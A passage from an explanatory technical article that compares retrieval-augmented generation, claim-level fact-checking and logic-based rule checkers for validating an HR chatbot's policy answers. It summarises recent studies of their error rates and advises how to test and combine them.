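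7. Test the scoring software too, by giving it answers whose grades are already known. Xiao and Cai found a scorer for tax questions that deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. After they fixed this and a fault in how it handled zero, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model. ConditionalQA's official scorer ignored questions that a model had failed to answer. Counting those as zero lowered one model's score from 58.0% to 47.2%. A validator's timeouts and failed translations should likewise count as answers it didn't approve.

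8. Run each question several times to see whether the verdict changes, but don't count the repeats as extra evidence. When calculating intervals, resample whole questions with all their runs, or whole sections of the handbook if many questions depend on the same rules. Alpay and Alpay did this with the six answers they had for each source. Publish the counts as well as the percentages, along with the waiting time and the cost per check.

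9. Trace every false approval to its cause, which may be a wrong rule, a wrong translation or a wrong grade. If the application revises rejected answers, repeat the test on the final answers that users would see.

10. Run the validator in the background at first, so that it records verdicts without affecting what employees see. After launch, have people grade a sample of approved answers every month and repeat the whole test whenever the policy, the chatbot or a translator model changes. Even if the validator itself stays the same, a worse chatbot will lower the share of its approvals that are right.

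## Comparing rule checking with retrieval and fact-checking

A company can make its chatbot more reliable without writing any rules in logic. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the generator the relevant pages of the handbook before it answers, and fact-checking compares the finished answer with those pages. Both are quicker to set up than a rule checker, and many companies already use RAG, so a rule checker is worth building only if it catches errors that these methods miss.

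### How retrieval works

Before any question arrives, a RAG system splits the company's documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one. It then computes an embedding for the question, and a retriever selects the passages with the most similar embeddings. Other retrievers count shared words, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight, and hybrid systems combine the two methods. A re-ranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each candidate passage, puts the most relevant passages first. The generator receives the question and the best few passages, and produces an answer.

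Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020, using passages from Wikipedia. Many later designs try to improve the search. For example, *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (Saxena, 2026) proposes guiding the search with a knowledge graph, so that people can see why the retriever chose a passage. Better search changes what the generator reads, but a basic RAG system doesn't check the answer against the passages afterwards.

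### How often the answers are still wrong

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight RAG systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The systems combined two retrievers with four generators, the newest of which was GPT-5. Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

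Long answers are part of the reason. With BM25 as its retriever, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. Only 1.5% of these claims lacked support, but 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. That share rose to 36% when the researchers replaced BM25 with an embedding-based retriever.

The exact percentages call for some caution because an unsupported claim may still be true and experts haven't reviewed the labels. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. This rate should never exceed the first, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6% and the first is 8.3%. They probably compared the answers with different texts when calculating the two rates.

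A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions. Das and colleagues conclude that the pattern held, but the system with the lowest rate on the civil code, 8.3%, had a rate of 33.8% on the new questions about the same code. Questions with a false premise were often difficult. For example, one asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

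Commercial products have similar problems. An earlier paper by the same group, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal AI systems.

Some of these errors come from the search and others from the generator. Butler and Butler (2026) separated the two in *Legal RAG Bench*, using 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They called an error a hallucination if the retrieved passages didn't support the answer. If the passages did support a wrong answer, they attributed the error to the search when the passage that settles the question was missing, and to the generator's reasoning when that passage had been retrieved.

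The retriever mattered much more than the generator. The best retriever found the deciding passage for 86% of questions, and 93% to 95% of the answers were right. The other two found it for 52% and 53%, and 73% to 77% of the answers were right. Switching the generator between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 changed average accuracy by less than two points. But the researchers' company, Isaacus, makes the best retriever, and they wrote each question so that a single passage would answer it, which makes finding that passage decisive. A question about parental leave may depend on three passages, which the generator also has to combine correctly.

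*SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems in which the model directs its own searches, lists other causes. Retrieved passages can be on the right topic but leave out the fact needed to answer the question, documents can contradict each other, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. If the model searches repeatedly, a claim it invents in one step can cause errors in the next.

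### How fact-checking works

A fact-checking pipeline splits a finished answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each and has a model compare the claim with the evidence. FEVER, a public test from 2018 with claims based on Wikipedia, established the usual three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC, a 2023 test with real claims from fact-checking organisations, added a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

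The evidence can come from a new search or from the passages the generator already used. A new search may find a relevant clause missing from those passages. Reusing them takes less computation but can only reveal that the answer misstates them or adds something. MiniCheck and RefChecker, which Amazon's researchers compared with ARc, also check claims against a supplied text.

### One question, three methods

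Suppose the parental-leave rule is on page 12 of the staff handbook. Page 31, in a chapter on probation, says that employees on probation can't take the leave, and page 40 says that the company pays 80% of salary during the leave. An employee writes, "I work full time and I've been here 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" The employee is on probation after moving to a new job within the company but doesn't mention it.

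With RAG, the retriever will almost certainly find page 12, but it may well miss page 31 because the question doesn't mention probation. The generator answers, "Yes, you are eligible for parental leave, at full pay." The eligibility comes from page 12, but the full pay is made up.

A fact-checker splits the answer into a claim about eligibility and a claim about pay. For the pay claim, it searches for "parental leave" and "full pay", finds page 40 and labels the claim "refuted". For the eligibility claim, it probably finds page 12 again and labels the claim "supported". If it also finds page 31, the right label is "not enough information", but the judge can only assign it correctly if it detects that the employee's probation status is unknown.

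A rule checker does the reverse. Its rule set already combines pages 12 and 31, so it labels the claim about eligibility "satisfiable" and returns one scenario in which the employee is on probation and one in which they aren't. The chatbot can then ask which applies. But the rule set has no variable for pay, so the checker only lists the false promise of full pay as untranslated text. If whoever drafted the rules had overlooked page 31, the checker would have approved the claim about eligibility as well.

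The same differences apply to other kinds of error. In this table, the last column assumes that the rule set and the translation are correct:

| Error in the answer | RAG alone | Fact-checker | Rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator never saw the deciding passage | Better search prevents some cases | Catches it if a new search finds the passage | Catches it, because the rule is already in the rule set |
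| The generator misread a passage | No check | Often catches it, unless the judge misreads it too | Catches it |
| The answer combines conditions wrongly, such as "or" for "and" | No check | Unreliable, because a model has to redo the reasoning | Catches it |
| The answer leaves out a condition | No check | Catches it only if the judge has the condition and applies it | Withholds approval, usually as "satisfiable" |
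| The rules don't cover the question | The generator may answer anyway | Can check the answer if some document covers it | Reports "no translations" |
| The answer cites a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support it | No check | Code can check that the source exists, and a judge can compare the contents | Doesn't check citations |

A false or outdated document in the collection can cause errors in both the generator's answer and the fact-check, but it does not affect a rule checker unless somebody turns it into a rule.

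### What "not enough information" leaves out

A fact-checker's "supported" and "refuted" correspond roughly to ARc's "valid" and "invalid". The remaining labels match less well, because "not enough information" covers several situations that call for different responses:

| Situation | Three-label fact-checker | ARc | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee hasn't said whether they are on probation | Not enough information | Satisfiable | Ask the employee |
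| The handbook doesn't mention sabbaticals | Not enough information | No translations | Pass the question to a person |
| "They" in the question could mean two people | Not enough information | Translation ambiguous | Ask who is meant |
| Two rules give opposite results for this employee | Not enough information | Impossible | Have the policy's owner fix the rules |

Giving the fact-checker more labels, as AVeriTeC did with "conflicting evidence", is only a partial remedy because language models don't reliably use them. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 AVeriTeC claims whose correct label was "conflicting", together with the evidence that human fact-checkers had collected on both sides. The models labelled 21% to 48% of the claims "supported" or "refuted", an error Xu calls cherry-pick override. In an earlier run, a panel of three models was given evidence that masks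 don't cause a lack of oxygen in healthy people but that long use may affect some people with lung disease. The panel labelled the claim that masks cause a lack of oxygen "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

The instructions had strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label and included three examples of its use. When Xu replaced them with a neutral list of labels, the error rates rose to between 59% and 64%. Models made a similar mistake when the evidence was insufficient. A better search could fix some of those cases, but it can't resolve a conflict when the prompt already contains the evidence for both sides.

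At least some of the models could recognise conflicting evidence. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two models answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims they had wrongly decided. This supports asking two narrow questions and using code to choose the label, much as a rule checker uses its solver to test whether a claim can be true and whether it can be false.

The rates are less certain than the pattern, partly because nobody has independently confirmed AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels. Xu also switched off the models' reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so models with more time to reason may do better.

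### Is the search or the judge at fault?

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching more helps when a fact-checker gets a claim wrong. They tracked the evidence for 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and a harder version of FEVER. A 9-billion-parameter model judged each claim. In the first test, the system searched small collections containing only relevant evidence, so the evidence was easy to find.

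A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, 56 of them despite having all the evidence. More elaborate searches used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

Many of the errors were needless abstentions. The system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" although the right label was "supported" or "refuted", and for 33 of them it had all the evidence. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge abstained. In the other 18, the judge gave a definite verdict and the system's safety rules overturned it. One rule required an extra check whenever a claim seemed to report what someone said. The system applied it to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misread "states" as a verb. That rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right.

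Five of the overturned verdicts contradicted the judge's own reasoning. In one, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found a passage saying that the holiday honours them, reasoned that the claim was false, and then entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported the claim, a safety rule changed the label to "not enough information". Using code to derive the label from the judge's assessment of each passage would have given the right label in all five cases.

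The second test used realistic collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on its harder version and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. On the two Wikipedia tests, almost all of the loss came from claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The system was right on 49 of these 65 claims with the small collections but on only 14 with the large one, because it found pages on the right subject and treated them as proof. This is the overconfidence that Xu measured. Extra searches didn't recover the lost accuracy.

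These results come mainly from one small model, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system. Ten judges from eight model families also abstained too often, on 8% to 38% of the claims with a definite answer, but in that comparison nobody checked whether the evidence was complete.

### More roles or a larger model

If judgement is the weak point, a company can use a larger model, ask the same model several times or give several models different roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, every system received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and none could search for more.

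Their multi-role system, the Tribunal, has one model propose findings for or against the claim and another look for counter-evidence. Both must quote their sources, and code checks the quotations. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side proposed it. Code derives the verdict from the findings that pass, or abstains if none do.

| System | Right, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Definite verdicts that were wrong | Calls per claim |
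|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 50 | 1.1 |
| One judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 146 | 28 | 1.1 |
| Vote of five, 9 billion parameters | 196 | 212 | 49 | 5.5 |
| Tribunal, 9 billion parameters | 164 | 166 | 36 | 3.7 |

The larger judge did worse overall because it answered "not enough information" far more often, though its definite verdicts were slightly more reliable. The smaller judge gave 35 more right definite verdicts and 22 more wrong ones. Counting only definite verdicts, the smaller judge is the better choice if a wrong one is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a missing right one. For a chatbot that promises refunds, a wrong verdict is probably worse than that.

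The Tribunal also lost mainly by abstaining. It worked better as a second opinion to the small judge, with the Tribunal's verdict used when it was definite and the judge's used otherwise. This combination got 195 claims right, almost the same as the vote of five, but used slightly more tokens. Choosing a larger auditor, or one from another model family, didn't make the Tribunal's definite verdicts more reliable.

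When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence, the systems they tested still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims. A solver can't do this unless the translator gives it an invented premise. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning here too, so their rankings may not apply to the best current models.

### Letting code decide the verdict

CLAIMGATE takes the final label away from the language model. Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMGATE*, built it to listen to conversations such as traffic stops and medical visits and check what people say about the rules. It runs on a single computer, so the recording never leaves the room. For each claim, it retrieves five official rules and has a model with 7 billion parameters fill in four fields:

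1. the claim, restated as a plain rule
2. the number of one of the five rules, or "none"
3. the deciding words of that rule
4. whether the two are the same, different or unrelated

Code turns "same" into "supported", "different" into "contradicted" and "unrelated" into "not covered". The output format lets the model cite only the five retrieved rules, so it can't invent a source.

The main test used 141 claims about traffic law in Florida and Texas. Forcha and colleagues counted a serious error when the system called a true claim false or a false claim true:

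| Version | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.1% | 5 |
| Model gives the label directly | 78.7% | 13 |
| Model sees only a 75-word extract of each rule | 75.9% | 15 |
| No retrieval | 59.6% | 20 |
| Ten rules instead of five | 85.1% | 10 |
| Larger model, 14 billion parameters | 83.0% | 13 |

Retrieval contributed most. The extracts did badly because the definition or exception that settles a claim is often elsewhere in the same section of the law. A company that uses RAG for its handbook can probably reduce errors by giving the generator whole sections.

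Forcha and colleagues attribute the drop in serious errors, from 13 to 5, to deriving the label in code. But the version with 13 errors also used a different prompt, so restating the claim and quoting the rule may account for some of the improvement. Most of the 13 errors involved negations such as "can't" or "don't need", which are easier to compare once the claim is written as a plain rule.

The full system made 28 errors, and in 23 of them it answered "not covered" although a rule settled the claim. It scored 87.8% on 148 claims about allergies, which used medical guidance instead of statutes, and again made five serious errors. The researchers wrote all of these claims themselves, so real speech may be harder. CLAIMGATE also compares a claim with one rule at a time, so it is poorly suited to the park-fee question, where several rules interact.

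*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal question-answering system that releases an answer if it passes a check by code, which doesn't test whether the answer is right. A drafter writes the answer in five fixed parts, with a citation for each claim. The code checks that the parts are in order and that every citation refers to a retrieved passage. A separate critic, which isn't given the drafter's reasoning, judges whether each passage supports its claim. If the answer passes the code's check, the system releases it with the critic's comments attached, even if the critic objects.

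On 185 legal questions, GANDR's answers were right and had only genuine citations 70.8% of the time, 11.3 percentage points more than the best alternative. A RAG system with a better search stage drew the right conclusion 60.5% of the time but often cited sources badly or not at all, so it scored 43.2% on the same measure. GANDR's lead over the best alternative shrank to about three points with GPT-5.4, which follows citation instructions better on its own.

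The critic did not improve accuracy, because 98.6% of answers passed the code's check on the first attempt. When Qian and colleagues instead required 95% of an answer's claims to pass the critic's audit, accuracy fell by 22.7 points to 48.1%. The critic rejected almost everything, and the rewrites made the answers worse.

The critic's comments were still useful. Two annotators with legal training judged 148 claims without seeing the critic's verdicts. They agreed with 80% of the critic's flags for poor support, and the critic caught 88% of the claims they judged poorly supported. In one answer, the drafter wrote that a contract didn't mention who owned intellectual property and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The clause existed, so the code's check passed, but the critic marked the claim as unsupported. A language model's audit can thus help a human reader find claims to check, even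 if it is too unreliable to control what gets published.

### Combining retrieval with rules

Some systems put rules into the RAG process itself. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) answers questions about companies' financial reports. The two researchers, both at AWS, used ARc's drafting tool to write more than 80 rules, such as the rule that return on assets equals net income divided by average total assets. They put these rules in the generator's prompt. No solver checks the answer afterwards, so the rules work only as instructions, despite the word "verified" in the system's full name.

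| Version | Answers rated correct |
|---|---|
| Retrieval by embeddings | 33.3% |
| With a re-ranker | 52.4% |
| With a calculator, Python and web search as well | 90.4% |
| With the rules as well | 94.7% |

The biggest gain came when the researchers added the tools and web search all at once. Web search may have helped as much as exact arithmetic, because the retriever missed the right document for about a third of the questions. The evidence for the rules is much weaker. All the retrieval hit rates in the study are multiples of 1/21, which suggests a test of about 21 questions. If so, the 4.3-point gain from the rules amounts to about one question. In addition, a language model graded the answers.

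*NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) goes further and runs the rules. A language model turns each relevant passage into a small Prolog program. A second call to the model picks the parts that match the question, and Prolog works out the answer. Every step of the result can be traced to the passage it came from.

One passage from the British government's website says that people who don't claim marriage allowance may be able to claim married couple's allowance if they or their partner were born before 6 April 1935. With the names shortened, the program contains these rules:

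```
eligible :- claims_marriage_allowance(false),
            born_before_1935_date(true).
not_eligible :- claims_marriage_allowance(true) ;
                born_before_1935_date(false).
```

The semicolon means "or". When Prolog reaches a fact about the user, the system asks the user for it. If the user doesn't know, the system tries both "true" and "false". If the answer is the same either way, the fact doesn't matter. Otherwise, the system reports that it needs more information, which is close to ARc's "satisfiable".

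The second rule, that everyone else is ineligible, is not in the passage. The model added it because it was instructed to write a negative version of every rule. NeSy-RAG therefore treats every "if" as "if and only if", and no person reviews the result. If a benefit has several routes to eligibility, a program based on one passage could wrongly classify someone as ineligible.

Gann and Gertz tested NeSy-RAG on 8,276 questions from ShARC, a benchmark about British government guidance, with a language model playing the user. NeSy-RAG answered 61.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.8% for a RAG system that used the same model and could also ask follow-up questions. It was also faster, taking 7.4 seconds per question compared with 11.4, partly because it could reuse its programs.

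The clearest difference was on questions that nobody could answer without more information. NeSy-RAG recognised 61% of these and the RAG system 19%. Even when the researchers gave the model the right passage and everything known about the user at the start, it recognised only 23%. But that version was right more often overall, at 64.1%, and was much better on questions with a definite answer. It got 77% of the "yes" cases right, compared with 53% for NeSy-RAG. NeSy-RAG wrongly classified 31% of the "yes" cases as needing more information, probably because its programs required facts that didn't matter.

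Part of NeSy-RAG's lead comes from a weak baseline, since the RAG system often rejected relevant passages as irrelevant. With a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, the RAG system reached 53.7%, but nobody has tried NeSy-RAG with that model. A system trained on ShARC's own examples scored 77.9%.

### Which method fits which task

| Task | Suitable method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or explaining a policy | RAG, with code that checks each citation | A real citation may not support the claim |
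| Answers from many documents that change often | RAG and a fact-checker that does its own search | Judges may treat a related page as proof |
| Eligibility, deadlines and fees under a stable policy | RAG for the wording and a rule checker for the decision | Somebody has to keep the rules up to date |
| Figures taken from reports | RAG to find them and code to calculate | The search may return the wrong year or company |
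| Many policies with nobody to review the rules | Programs drafted from passages, used to choose follow-up questions | An "if" may have become an "only if" |
| Professional research, where a person reads every answer | RAG with an audit of each claim | The audit should guide the reader, not block answers |

Before adding anything to an existing RAG system, a company should take about 50 wrong answers and check whether the passage needed to answer correctly was in the prompt. If it usually wasn't, better search is the cheapest improvement. If it was, more searching won't help much, and the company should check whether the generator invented details, which a fact-checker can catch, or combined conditions wrongly, which is a better reason to write rules.

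Combining these methods makes sense for a leave chatbot. RAG supplies the handbook pages, and the generator writes the answer. The rule checker checks claims about eligibility, and the application sends any untranslated claims, such as the promise of full pay, to a fact-checker. None of the studies above measured this combination, so the company would have to test it on its own questions.

The application also needs a policy for when the checkers disagree. If either checker finds a contradiction, the application should hold the answer back. If the fact-checker returns "supported" and the rule checker returns "satisfiable", the application should treat the answer as unproven, because the fact-checker may have found only page 12 and the employee may be on probation.
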